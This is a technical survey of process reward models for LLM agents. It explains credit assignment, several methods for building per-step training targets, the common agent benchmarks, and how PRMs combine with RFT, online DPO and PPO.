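# Process reward models for multi-step LLM agents, compared with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, online DPO and PPO

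## Agent tasks, delayed rewards and the problem of credit

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step a language model takes in a task. Researchers first built PRMs to check written mathematics solutions line by line. They have since built them for LLM agents, which are large language models that act in an environment, such as a website or a simulated house, and read the result of each action before choosing the next. An agent usually receives a success or failure signal only at the end of a task. A PRM scores the steps in between, and developers use those scores to pick the agent's next action or to train the agent.

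A developer needs a training method to change an agent using these scores, and three are common. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) retrains the model on its own successful attempts. Online direct preference optimisation (online DPO) takes pairs of the model's fresh responses and makes the better one in each pair more likely. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement learning method that trains the model towards higher reward while limiting the size of each update. All three can use a PRM's scores or the final result alone, so a PRM and PPO are often parts of one system.

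### How an agent task runs

An agent task starts with an instruction, such as to buy a certain shoe. At each step the agent writes its reasoning and then an action, and the environment returns an observation, such as a new web page or a sentence about what is in a drawer. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, defines the agent's situation at step $t$, written $s_t$, as the whole history of observations and actions so far. The definition uses the history because the agent never sees the full state of the world. For example, it cannot know what is in a closed cabinet until it opens it.

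The policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions: the probability that it takes action $a$ in situation $s$. For an LLM agent the policy is the language model itself. One complete run, from the first step to the last, is an attempt, written $\tau$ (papers say trajectory or rollout). The probability that the agent produces the actions in an attempt, given what the environment returned, is the product of the step probabilities:

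$$\pi(\tau \mid u) = \prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $u$ is the instruction. When the attempt ends, because the agent finishes or hits a limit on steps, the environment computes one number $r(u,\tau)$ between 0 and 1, the outcome reward.

Choudhury points out that an agent task involves two decision processes, one inside the other. The outer process runs over steps, and the inner one runs over tokens, the word fragments that make up each step. The standard software for training chat models works on the inner process, within a single reply, and does not account for the replies before and after it.

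When a twenty-step attempt fails, the reward of 0 applies to the whole attempt, but some of the steps were probably fine. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which steps caused a success or a failure. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual methods for training on single replies, including DPO and PPO, do no explicit credit assignment across steps when developers apply them to agents, and may therefore need a great many attempts to learn from. As the product above shows, training a model to reproduce a successful attempt raises the probability of every step in it, including the wasted ones.

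### Q, V and advantage

Reinforcement learning has standard quantities for the worth of a single step. $Q(s,a)$ is the expected final reward if the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then carries on with its policy. $V(s)$ is the expected final reward from situation $s$, averaged over the actions the policy would take there. The advantage is the difference: how much better an action is than the policy's average at that point. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, write them in this form, though with $A$ for the advantage:

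$$Q(s_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(u,\tau)\mid s_t,a_t\big], \qquad V(s_t)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s_t,a)\big], \qquad \mathrm{Adv}(s_t,a_t)=Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_t)$$

Choudhury's version adds a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less; set it to 1 and the two agree. (Choudhury, at Cornell, also named his method AgentPRM. The methods are unrelated, and the labels AgentPRM (Cornell) and AgentPRM (Fudan) will keep them apart.)

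To illustrate these quantities with numbers, suppose an agent is told to "put a clean mug on the shelf" and makes ten attempts, each starting with a dirty mug in plain view. In five attempts, the agent first takes the dirty mug (action A). In four of those five, it then washes the mug (A1), and three of the four succeed. In the fifth, it skips the washing (A2) and fails. In the other five attempts, it first searches a cabinet (B), perhaps for a mug that is already clean, and one of these attempts succeeds.

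Four of the ten attempts succeed, so at the start $V = 0.4$. Three of the five that take the mug succeed, so $Q(A) = 3/5 = 0.6$. One of the five that choose B succeeds, so $Q(B) = 1/5 = 0.2$. Once the agent holds the mug, $V = 0.6$, $Q(A1) = 3/4 = 0.75$ and $Q(A2) = 0/1 = 0$.

| Action | Attempts | Successes | Q | V just before | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: take the mug | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | +0.2 |
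| B: search a cabinet | 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| A1: wash it (after A) | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.6 | +0.15 |
| A2: skip washing (after A) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 |

$Q(A)$ equals $V$ after A because no reward arrives between the two steps. The expected final reward is therefore the same whether it is assigned to the action or to the resulting situation. Xi and colleagues use this to write the advantage of a step as its Q minus the Q of the step before. For washing, this gives 0.75 − 0.6 = 0.15. The shortcut is exact when an action always has the same result, but holds only on average when results vary.

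The outcome reward alone, by contrast, gives a 0 to both good opening steps of the attempt that took the mug, washed it and still failed for some later reason. It gives a 1 to the one cabinet search that happened to end in success, although searching was the worse way to begin. Such errors average out over thousands of attempts, but not over ten. The Q-values are also unreliable with so few attempts, since $Q(A2)$ rests on only one.

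The values also depend on the policy. $Q(B) = 0.2$ means that this agent rarely finishes the task when it starts by searching cabinets, not that searching cabinets is a mistake. If the agent became better at searching, the same step would have a higher value, and a PRM trained on the old attempts would be out of date.

### The test environments

Most experiments on PRMs for agents use a handful of simulators, where an attempt requires few resources and a program checks the result.

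The mug task imitates one from *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), which turned simulated household chores into text games of six types, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. If a command fails, the game displays "Nothing happens" without giving a reason. Of the 274 test tasks, 140 are in rooms that also appear in training and 134 are in new rooms. Each attempt either succeeds or fails, with no partial credit.

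WebShop is more forgiving. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, built a shopping site with 1.18 million real products, where the agent searches, clicks and finally buys. The reward is the share of the requirements that the purchase meets:

$$r = r_{\text{type}} \cdot \frac{\text{attributes met} + \text{options met} + \text{price met}}{\text{attributes asked} + \text{options asked} + 1}$$

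The factor $r_{\text{type}}$ lowers the reward for the wrong kind of product. One request is for a waterproof, soft-soled sneaker in black and blue for under 90 dollars. It has four requirements, so the right shoe in the wrong colour earns 0.75. Researchers report the average reward times 100 as the "score", and count a success only when the reward is exactly 1. When Yao and colleagues added reinforcement learning to an agent trained on human demonstrations, the score rose from 59.9 to 62.4 while the success rate fell from 29.1% to 28.7%. The agent bought sooner, looked at fewer products and chose the wrong options more often. A gain in WebShop score is therefore weaker evidence of improvement if the success rate does not also rise.

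*ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) sets 30 tasks from the primary-school science curriculum, such as finding out whether a fork conducts electricity. Each step offers about 200,000 combinations of action and object, few of them sensible. The score rises from 0 to 1 as the agent meets subgoals, so the environment could in principle reward an agent along the way. *Trial and Error* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2024) trains agents in ScienceWorld but uses only the final score.

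BabyAI, by Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues (2018), is a grid of rooms with keys, balls, boxes and doors. A failed mission earns 0, and a successful one earns $1 - 0.9\,n/n_{\max}$, where $n$ is the number of steps taken and $n_{\max}$ the number allowed. An agent that succeeds in a quarter of the allowed steps gets 0.775, so an average reward of 0.8 means that more than four in five missions succeeded. *ADaPT*, by Prasad, Koller and colleagues (2023), introduced TextCraft, in which the agent crafts Minecraft items. A beehive, for example, needs planks and honeycomb, which may need crafting first, but only the finished item earns the reward.

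The last environment, ColBench, comes from Zhou and colleagues. The agent works with a second language model that plays a human and can see the finished product the agent is supposed to recreate. In the programming half, the agent has to ask about details missing from the request, then write a Python function, which hidden unit tests score as 0 or 1. In the design half, it writes a web page, and the reward measures how visually similar the page is to the target.

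The lengths in the table below are averages over demonstration attempts. Song and colleagues counted them for the first three environments, and Xi, Ding and colleagues (2024) for the first five in *AgentGym*, a collection of many environments with one interface.

| Environment | Average length in steps | Limits in use | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 10.1 to 13.3 | 30 | success or failure |
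| WebShop | 4.9 to 5.1 | 6 or 10 | 0 to 1; success only at 1 |
| ScienceWorld | 14.4 to 19.9 | 30 or 100 | 0 to 1, by subgoals |
| BabyAI | 5.7 | 20 | 0 on failure; more for a quicker success |
| TextCraft | 8.0 | 20 | success or failure |
| ColBench | at most 10 | 10 | code: 0 or 1; design: 0 to 1 |

Task length depends heavily on what counts as a step. In the original BabyAI, a step is a single move such as "turn left", and demonstrations on the harder levels average more than 80 steps. The text version in *AgentGym* uses commands such as "pickup green key 1", which bring the average under six. These tasks are short by any count, but they are still the ones usually used for testing. *T$^2$PO* (2026) and *STAPO* (2026), for example, both train agents on ALFWorld and WebShop.

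### Outcome models and process models

Outside a simulator, there is often no program that can check the result, so a learned model has to judge it instead. An outcome reward model (ORM) reads a whole attempt and predicts whether it carried out the instruction, while a PRM scores each step. For the attempt that skipped the washing, a good ORM returns one low score. A good PRM returns a fairly high score for taking the mug and then a very low one, which also locates the mistake. But training a PRM requires a label for every step, whereas an ORM needs only one per attempt.

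Scoring individual steps began in work on mathematics. In 2022 Uesato and colleagues compared feedback on final answers with feedback on every step, using grade-school problems, and found that the two led to similar final performance. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) repeated the comparison with a stronger model and harder problems. People labelled about 800,000 solution steps as positive, negative or neutral. A PRM trained on those labels then picked the best of many candidate solutions to each problem. Its picks were correct for 78.2% of a 500-problem test set, well ahead of an ORM's. Lightman and colleagues used the PRM only to select solutions, not to train the model that wrote them, so their result provides little direct evidence about PRMs as a training signal.

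Labelling each step as correct or incorrect does not carry over simply to agents. A line of algebra is usually valid or invalid regardless of who finishes the problem, but Xi and colleagues argue in the Fudan paper that an agent's actions have no such clear-cut correctness. An agent that clicks the wrong link can press the back button and lose only one step. Leaving the page where it should post a comment seems to move an agent away from its goal, but is necessary if it has to log in first. For this reason, both AgentPRM methods train the PRM to predict Q, the chance of eventual success, instead of correctness.

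An agent also does not know what its actions will lead to. In mathematics, the next state is the solution so far plus the new line, so a program can generate many continuations and compare them. Choudhury describes agent environments as unknown and random, and concludes that this kind of search becomes impractical. Some simulators are not random. WebShop's pages and search engine respond to the same action in the same way every time, but the agent cannot see how the search engine works, so the effect on it is much the same. In ColBench, another language model writes the replies, so they can vary between attempts.

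Some actions also can't be undone. In WebShop, most clicks are reversible, but "Buy" ends the attempt. In ScienceWorld, an overheated object can burn to ash, and a plant without water dies. One badly scored step in these environments can make an agent fail the whole task, whereas a bad line in a proof can be crossed out with only a loss of time.

### Two separate choices

Training an agent on its own attempts requires deciding where the score comes from and how it changes the policy. The table's columns show the source of the score, and its rows show how the score changes the policy, if at all. The top row is best-of-N, which uses the score only to select among candidates and leaves the policy unchanged. The bottom row includes GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which judges each attempt against the average reward of several attempts at the same task. PPO does not fit entirely into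 one column, because it usually trains its own value model, an estimate of V, even when the only reward comes at the end.

| How the policy changes | One score per attempt (outcome reward or ORM) | One score per step (PRM) |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | best-of-N over whole attempts | best-of-N over single steps, as in AgentPRM (Cornell) |
| Imitate what scored well | RFT | rejection sampling on PRM scores, an option Choudhury names |
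| Favour the better of a pair | multi-turn DPO on whole attempts, as in Song and colleagues | online DPO, as in AgentPRM (Cornell) |
| Reinforcement learning | PPO or GRPO on the final reward | PPO, as in AgentPRM (Fudan) |

Comparing two entries in the same row tests the effect of the score's source, and comparing two in the same column tests the effect of the update. Many published comparisons change both, for instance by comparing a PRM with best-of-N against plain RFT, so a difference in success rates could come from either.

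## How per-step reward models are trained

To train a PRM, a developer needs recorded steps, a target score for each step, and a loss, which is a formula that measures how far the model's scores are from the targets. The agent produces steps whenever it attempts a task, but the target scores are hard to get because the environment returns only one number per attempt.

Work on mathematics supplied the first solutions, which *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reviews. One is human judgement of each step, as in the 800,000 labels of Lightman and colleagues. A method called Math-Shepherd instead samples continuations from a step and counts the step as good if they can still reach the right answer. Another, PQM, trains the scores to rank steps by their Q-values. For yes-or-no labels the usual loss is cross-entropy, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*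 (2025) writes as a sum over the $K$ steps of a solution:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big[\,y_i\log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big]$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one, and $p_i$ is the PRM's score. The loss is small when good steps score near 1 and bad steps near 0.

*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes human labels as prohibitively expensive for long agent attempts, and none of the methods below uses them.

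### Averaging over shared steps

AgentPRM (Cornell) computes its targets in the same way as the mug table. The current agent makes many attempts at each task, and Choudhury files them in a dictionary under every pair of situation and action that they pass through. The target for a pair is the average return of the attempts filed there:

$$\hat Q(s,a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}(s,a)|}\sum_{\tau\in\mathcal{G}(s,a)}\;\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,r_k$$

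$\mathcal{G}(s,a)$ is the set of attempts that pass through the pair, $t$ is the step at which they do so, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 1$ and a reward only at the end, the target is the share of those attempts that succeeded, which is 0.6 for taking the mug (A) and 0.2 for searching a cabinet (B). It estimates the current agent's chance of success after that action, so it is lower if the agent sometimes fails after a good start.

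The PRM, written $Q_\phi$, learns these fractions with a "soft" version of the cross-entropy loss. With $q$ for the target $\hat Q(s,a)$ and $p$ for the prediction $Q_\phi(s,a)$, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,q\log p + (1-q)\log(1-p)\,\big]$$

The only change is that the target is a fraction instead of 0 or 1. The loss is lowest when the prediction equals that fraction. For action A, whose fraction is 0.6, a prediction of 0.6 gives a loss of 0.67, while a prediction of 0.9 gives 0.98.

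The dictionary's weakness is that attempts share few situations after the early steps of a task. A situation is the whole history so far, so two attempts share one only if everything before it was identical. When only one attempt passes through a pair, the "average" is that attempt's result, so each such step of a lucky attempt gets a high target. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, object that grouping identical situations fails in open-ended language tasks, where situations hardly ever repeat exactly. This objection applies less to a trained PRM than to a method that uses the group averages directly, because a neural network also averages over similar situations, though it still needs many attempts for the luck to cancel out.

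Choudhury tried one remedy for noisy targets. Suppose a reference policy $\mu$ of moderate quality is available, along with plenty of its attempts. The target can then become a mixture,

$$(1-\alpha)\,\hat Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\mathrm{Adv}^{\mu}(s,a)$$

where $\mathrm{Adv}^{\mu}$ is the advantage under the reference policy. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 amounts to learning from the reference policy alone. Choudhury used 0.5, with 10,000 attempts by the agent and 70,000 by the reference policy, and training became steadier. The saving is real only if the reference attempts already exist.

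### Absolute or relative scores

A PRM trained on $\hat Q$ predicts an absolute number, but the developer often needs only a comparison. Online DPO ranks two responses to the same situation, and best-of-N ranks several. Choudhury therefore also trained a PRM on comparisons. For each situation, he listed the actions the agent had tried and kept the pairs whose $\hat Q$ differed by at least a margin $\delta$. The loss was the Bradley-Terry loss, which is standard for learning from preferences:

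$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(Q_\phi(s,a_1)-Q_\phi(s,a_2)\big)\big]$$

Action $a_1$ is the better action, and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. With a margin of 0.3, the mug attempts would yield two pairs: A over B, with a gap of 0.4, and washing (A1) over not washing (A2), with a gap of 0.75.

Choudhury trained both kinds of PRM on 70,000 ALFWorld attempts, and the resulting agents did about equally well. There were good reasons to expect the relative version to do better. Advantages usually vary less than Q-values, which makes training steadier, and it seems easier to tell which of two actions is better than to score one action on a scale that covers every task. Choudhury's explanation is that the relative version had less training data. It discards any situation that occurs only once, because there is no second action to compare, and this removes most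 of the data.

The result is hard to interpret because each comparison may have improved the PRM more than each absolute target did, but the smaller dataset may have cancelled the benefit. An experiment with equal numbers of comparisons and absolute targets would separate the two effects.

Adding the same constant to every action's score in a situation leaves the relative loss unchanged, so the scores cannot be used to compare how promising different situations are. This does not affect the ranking of actions within one situation, but it matters if a search has to choose between two unfinished attempts that have reached different situations.

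### Branching from each step

A developer who cannot wait for situations to recur can make them recur. The agent makes one attempt, and the program then returns to each step and lets the agent continue from there several times. Xi and colleagues used this method, which comes from Math-Shepherd, as the rival to their own. They ran 16 continuations after every step and labelled the step 1 if any of them succeeded:

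$$\hat Q(s_t,a_t)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if any continuation succeeds}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This label is much more generous than an average. If the agent has a chance $p$ of succeeding from a given step, at least one of 16 independent continuations succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^{16}$. This is 97% for $p=0.2$ and still 56% for $p=0.05$. The label therefore mostly indicates whether success is still possible after a step.

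In mathematics, this label comes close to separating valid lines from invalid ones. It is much less informative for agents. A shopping agent can go back after clicking the wrong product, so that click would tend to earn a 1 as well. The labels are generous because one success among the 16 results is enough, not because of branching. Averaging the 16 results would give an ordinary estimate of Q with the same compute.

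Branching also requires returning to an earlier state. A text game can be restarted and the same commands replayed. Outside a simulator, as Oh and colleagues point out, an agent may have sent an email or deleted a file, so the next step can't be run 16 times from the same state.

### Passing back the best result in a tree

*QLASS* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) organises an agent's attempts at each training task into a tree. The task description is the root, each step is a node, and a node's children are the different actions the agent tried next. The agent first learns to imitate expert attempts, then explores the task to grow the tree.

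A full tree would be enormous, so Lin and colleagues prune it in two ways. They let it branch only in the early part of an attempt, such as the first three to five steps. When a branch ends with a reward of zero, they also stop expanding the nodes along it, which directs the remaining effort towards branches that have earned something. The final rewards then travel from the leaves back to the root:

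$$Q(s_t,a_t) = r_t + \gamma\max_{a_{t+1}\in\mathcal{C}_t} Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})$$

Each step inherits the value of its best child in $\mathcal{C}_t$, the set of its children. A second language model, which starts as a copy of the imitation-trained agent, learns to predict these values by minimising the squared error $(\hat q_t - q_t)^2$.

Suppose the ten mug attempts are all the data there is, and that they serve both as the continuations for the any-success rule and as the branches of a tree, with no discount. The three rules give these targets:

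| Action | Average result | Any success | Best child |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: take the mug | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| B: search a cabinet | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| A1: wash it | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| A2: skip washing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only averaging separates A from B, because the other two rules need just one success and one cabinet search ended in success. Skipping the washing counts as a mistake under all three rules, although this is based on a single attempt. With a discount below 1, the tree could give a higher value to whichever opening reached success in fewer steps.

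The average measures how well the current policy performs. The best-child value is optimistic because it assumes the agent will always choose the best continuation found so far. The any-success label is similarly optimistic because it reflects only the best of 16 tries.

Optimism can be justified if the agent will choose each step with the PRM's help. It will then perform better than the agent that explored the tree, and an average over the old agent's mistakes would undervalue early steps that need careful follow-up. But when an environment responds unpredictably, the highest-valued child may just have been lucky, and taking the maximum passes its inflated value to every step before it.

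Lin and colleagues compared the rules on the same trees. They trained three PRMs, one on best-child values, one on averages, and one on the final reward copied to every step, and used each to collect attempts for further training of the agent. Best-child values produced the best agent, and averages did slightly better than copied rewards. However, the comparison is probably unfair to averaging. Pruning cuts back the branches that failed, so an average over the surviving branches overstates the agent's chances. A maximum depends only on the best branch, so it is less sensitive to how many bad ones are missing.

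### Letting the model's own scores fill in

AgentPRM (Fudan) avoids fresh continuations by using the PRM's current scores as stand-ins for them. This is temporal-difference learning, an old idea in reinforcement learning: if the score jumps from one step to the next, the earlier score was probably off. Write $M_t$ for the PRM's current score of step $t$. The surprise at that step is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma M_t - M_{t-1}$$

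Xi and colleagues add up the surprises from step $t$ onwards, giving later ones less weight, and use the sum to correct the previous score. The weighting scheme is generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which PPO also commonly uses:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{k\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^k\,\delta_{t+k}, \qquad \hat Q_t = M_{t-1} + \hat A_t$$

The target for the final step is the outcome reward. For earlier steps, $\lambda$ sets the weight of the actual outcome relative to the PRM's scores for intermediate steps. At $\lambda = 1$ the PRM's later scores have no effect on the target, and at $\lambda = 0$ only the next temporal-difference error counts.

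The mug attempt that went wrong after the washing shows the effect. Suppose the PRM scores taking the mug at 0.6 and washing it at 0.75, and the third and last step then fails. We set $\gamma$ to 1, use the paper's $\lambda$ of 0.95, and count the last surprise as the outcome minus the previous score, or $-0.75$. The target for washing is then $0.6 + 0.15 + 0.95\times(-0.75)$, or about 0.04, and the target for taking the mug is about 0.07. This attempt therefore gives both good steps targets near zero. The PRM recovers a sensible value only because other attempts contain the same steps and end well.

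More generally, a step $n$ steps before the last takes a share $\lambda^n$ of its target directly from the outcome. For the first step, this share is 81% in a five-step WebShop attempt and 38% in a 20-step attempt. On the short tasks that Xi and colleagues used, the targets are therefore similar to those produced by copying the final result to every step. As in the averaging method, the targets reflect the current policy.

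The larger departure is in the loss, which has two parts. The first is the squared error of the score, and the second is the squared error of the change in score from one step to the next:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac12\big(M_t-\hat Q_t\big)^2\Big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big((M_t-M_{t-1})-(\hat Q_t-\hat Q_{t-1})\big)^2\Big]$$

Xi and colleagues call the two quantities promise and progress, and weight them with $\beta=1$. If the true values of taking and washing the mug are 0.6 and 0.75, a PRM that predicts 0.5 and 0.65 is wrong by 0.1 each time but has the improvement exactly right, so the second part is zero. A PRM that predicts 0.7 and 0.65 is also wrong by 0.1 each time, but its predicted value falls when the mug is washed, so the second part adds 0.04. When Xi and colleagues removed the second part, the PRM chose worse attempts and steps on the agent tasks. The second part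 treats the change in Q as the advantage, which is inexact when the same action can have different results.

Xi and colleagues also measured how many tokens each method used for sampling. For each task, they sampled 16 complete attempts for the temporal-difference method, and one attempt with 16 continuations per step for branching. Branching used 1.9 times as many tokens on WebShop, 2.8 times as many on BabyAI and 1.5 times as many on mathematics problems.

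Those ratios would be larger on longer tasks. If every attempt lasts $T$ steps, 16 complete attempts take $16T$ steps. Branching takes $T$ steps for the original attempt and $16\,T(T-1)/2$ for the continuations, so the ratio is roughly $(T-1)/2$. This gives about 2 for a five-step WebShop task, close to the measured 1.9, and between 9 and 10 for a 20-step task.

The PRM that required less compute was also somewhat better at choosing among attempts. But the branching method used the any-success label, so its weaker scores here could come from that crude label rather than from branching itself.

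### Learning from an expert's demonstrations

InversePRM, also by Choudhury, needs only expert demonstrations, whereas all the methods so far need a program that checks whether an attempt succeeded. It adapts inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour. The usual form alternates between finding a reward under which the expert scores higher than the agent and training the agent to maximise that reward. Running a full PRM procedure inside each round would be very slow.

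Choudhury's shortcut is to write the reward for a single step in terms of Q:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,Q(s',a')$$

where $s'$ is the next situation and $a'$ is an action that the current policy would take there, averaged over its choices. The reasoning is that $Q(s,a)$ is the reward for this step plus the discounted value of everything after it, so subtracting the later value leaves the reward. A developer can then train Q directly and never has to represent the reward separately.

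The training task is classification. Steps from the expert's demonstrations form a positive set $\mathcal{D}^+$, and steps from all of the agent's past attempts form a negative set $\mathcal{D}^-$. For every step in both sets, the current policy supplies a fresh next action $a'$. The classifier has to tell the sets apart from the difference in Q alone:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}^+}\big[\log\sigma(d)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}^-}\big[\log(1-\sigma(d))\big], \qquad d = Q_\phi(s,a)-\gamma Q_\phi(s',a')$$

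(Choudhury prints a plus sign before the second term. It must be a slip, since minimising that version would push the agent's own steps towards the positive label.)

The resulting score reflects how much more often the expert takes a step than the agent does, not the step's probability of success. Suppose the expert always starts by taking the mug, while the agent does so half the time. A perfect classifier looking only at opening steps would give "take the mug" a probability of $1/(1+0.5)$, about 0.67, of coming from the expert, and "search a cabinet" a probability of 0. The reward signal weakens as the agent comes to resemble the expert, and it gives no credit for a good method that the expert never used.

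Demonstrations can also take a lot of resources to produce. Choudhury's expert was an 8-billion-parameter model that had itself been trained with feedback from GPT-4o, and it succeeded on 91% of the ALFWorld test tasks.

*On Learning to Think with Action Process Reward Models* trains an agent to produce the reasoning missing from records that contain only a person's actions. Software can log these actions while someone does a job, so they are easier to collect than reasoning. The agent writes candidate thoughts, and each thought receives a reward based on how likely it makes the action the person took next. This gives every step a score without labels or a success check, but the score applies to the thought, not the choice of action.

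### Preferences between whole attempts

It is often easier to say which of two attempts went better than to score their steps. SWEET-RL starts from pairs of attempts at the same task, $\tau^+$ with the higher final reward and $\tau^-$ with the lower. Zhou and colleagues train a critic, their name for the step-scoring model, so that its step scores add up to more for the better attempt:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,S(\tau^+)-S(\tau^-)\,]\big), \qquad S(\tau)=\sum_t A_\theta(o_t,a_t,c)$$

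$S(\tau)$ is the sum of an attempt's step scores, and $\beta$ is a scaling constant. $A_\theta$ is the critic's estimate of the advantage, $o_t$ is the history so far, and $c$ is information that the agent never receives. In ColBench, $c$ is the reference solution, which is the finished code or web page. A critic with the reference code can score a question about an unstated edge case as useful, even if the agent later fails to use the answer.

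The loss contains no step labels, so the critic learns how to divide credit among steps partly from the overlap between attempts. If two mug attempts both take the mug and differ only in the washing, the score for taking the mug appears in both sums and cancels, so training on that pair changes only the scores of the later steps. When two attempts share no steps, the pair determines only the difference between their total scores, and many ways of dividing each total fit equally well. The critic then depends on patterns across many pairs and on the reference solution.

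Zhou and colleagues also changed the form of the score. A reward model usually has a new output layer that produces a number. Their critic for the programming tasks uses the language model's existing word probabilities:

$$A_\theta(o_t,a_t,c) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{l=1}^{n}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^l\mid o_t,a_t^{<l},c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^l\mid o_t,a_t^{<l},c)}$$

The sum runs over the $n$ tokens of the agent's response, where $\pi_\theta$ is the critic and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model the critic started from. A response scores well if training has made it more probable.

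Each of these choices affected the agent that Zhou and colleagues later trained on the scores. With the full critic, the agent solved 40.4% of the programming tasks. It solved 36.2% when the critic used a new output layer instead of word probabilities, and 31.2% when the critic had no reference solution. Without the division by $n$, the agent's responses became shorter and shorter, and it solved only 3.6%.

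Zhou and colleagues also trained another critic to predict the chance of success as an absolute number, and it was clearly worse at picking good steps than the SWEET-RL critic. But the two critics differed in their output layers as well as their losses, and the 36.2% result shows that the output layer matters by itself. Neither this experiment nor Choudhury's isolates the effect of using an absolute rather than a relative loss.

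### Ratios between two models

iStar, the method of Liu and colleagues, uses a similar ratio without the reference solution and keeps the PRM up to date while the agent trains. The PRM $\pi_\phi$ is a second language model, by default initialised from the same model as the agent. The score for a step is

$$r_\phi(o_{1:t},a_t) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(a_t\mid o_{1:t},x)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(a_t\mid o_{1:t},x)}$$

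where $x$ is the task and $\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}$ is the agent as it was just before the current update. With the $\beta$ of 0.05 that Liu and colleagues use, a step that the PRM makes twice as probable as the agent does scores about 0.035.

In each training round, the outcome reward sorts the agent's attempts into better and worse. The PRM then trains on pairs of better and worse attempts with multi-turn DPO, whose loss compares the total step scores of the two attempts. Liu and colleagues show that this is the Bradley-Terry model with a reward for every step. Tokens produced by the environment do not count towards the totals. Because the method needs only preferences, it also works where no program can check success. In SOTOPIA, a social simulation, a language model graded the conversations from 0 to 10, and those above 6 counted as better.

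The labels require no extra attempts because they come from those the agent already makes for its own training. The method does add a second model to update in every round, which Liu and colleagues describe as relatively little work compared with generating the attempts. They score whole steps because success on WebShop was 82.0% instead of 89.1% when they gave each token its own reward, although each figure comes from one training run.

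Most published language models have already been through reinforcement learning, and their developers sometimes release the earlier version too. Oh and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, one can compute an advantage by comparing the two versions, without training a PRM. They call it the progress advantage.

The argument starts from the usual objective, which rewards the policy $\pi$ for high returns and charges it for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In a single situation, the policy maximises

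$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q^*(s,a)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how different the two policies are. The best policy raises the reference probability of each action according to its value:

$$\pi^*(a\mid s) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}}{Z(s)}, \qquad V^*(s)=\beta\log Z(s)$$

$Z(s)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

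$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)} = Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$$

If reinforcement learning has raised the probability of taking the mug from 0.5 to 0.8, the advantage of taking it is $0.47\beta$ and the advantage of searching a cabinet is $-0.92\beta$. These are not exactly the plain advantages defined for the mug table, because $V^*$ includes the penalty for deviating from the reference policy.

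Earlier work on mathematics treated the same ratio as the reward for a step, which is correct only if every action has a predictable result. Oh and colleagues show that in a random environment, an extra term appears, equal to the gap between the value of the current state and the expected value of the next. Treating the ratio as an advantage avoids this problem because $Q^*$ already averages over the possible results of an action.

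The trained model has to be the best possible solution to its training objective, which no real model exactly is. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is "barely falsifiable" for public models, because developers seldom publish how they trained them. Many training methods also limit the size of each update instead of penalizing the model for moving away from the reference. Oh and colleagues prove that such a limit keeps a model close to its reference, but in ordinary PPO the limit applies to one update at a time, and over thousands of updates a model can move far from where it started.

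The score also describes the optimal agent for the rewards the model's developer used, rather than the current agent or the best agent for the task at hand. If those rewards had little to do with tidying houses, the ratio may be of little use on the mug task.

The results depend heavily on the reference model. If it is too close to the trained model, the ratio barely varies. If it is too far away, general differences in writing style outweigh differences in quality. Oh and colleagues tested this on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, with an agent they had trained themselves so that they knew its true starting point. They used the score to choose one of 128 attempts at each of 64 puzzles. With the true starting point as the reference, the chosen attempt was successful every time. With an earlier base model as a substitute, which is typically all that a user of a public model has, choosing by score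 was only 4.1 percentage points better than choosing at random. Using an average of the base and trained models' weights as the reference recovered about 60% of the difference.

### Asking a general model

An outside model can also judge each step directly. Developers have often used a chat model for this, but it is slow and can base its judgments on irrelevant features. Zhou and colleagues found that the length and format of a response easily distracted an 8-billion-parameter judge, even when it had the reference solution.

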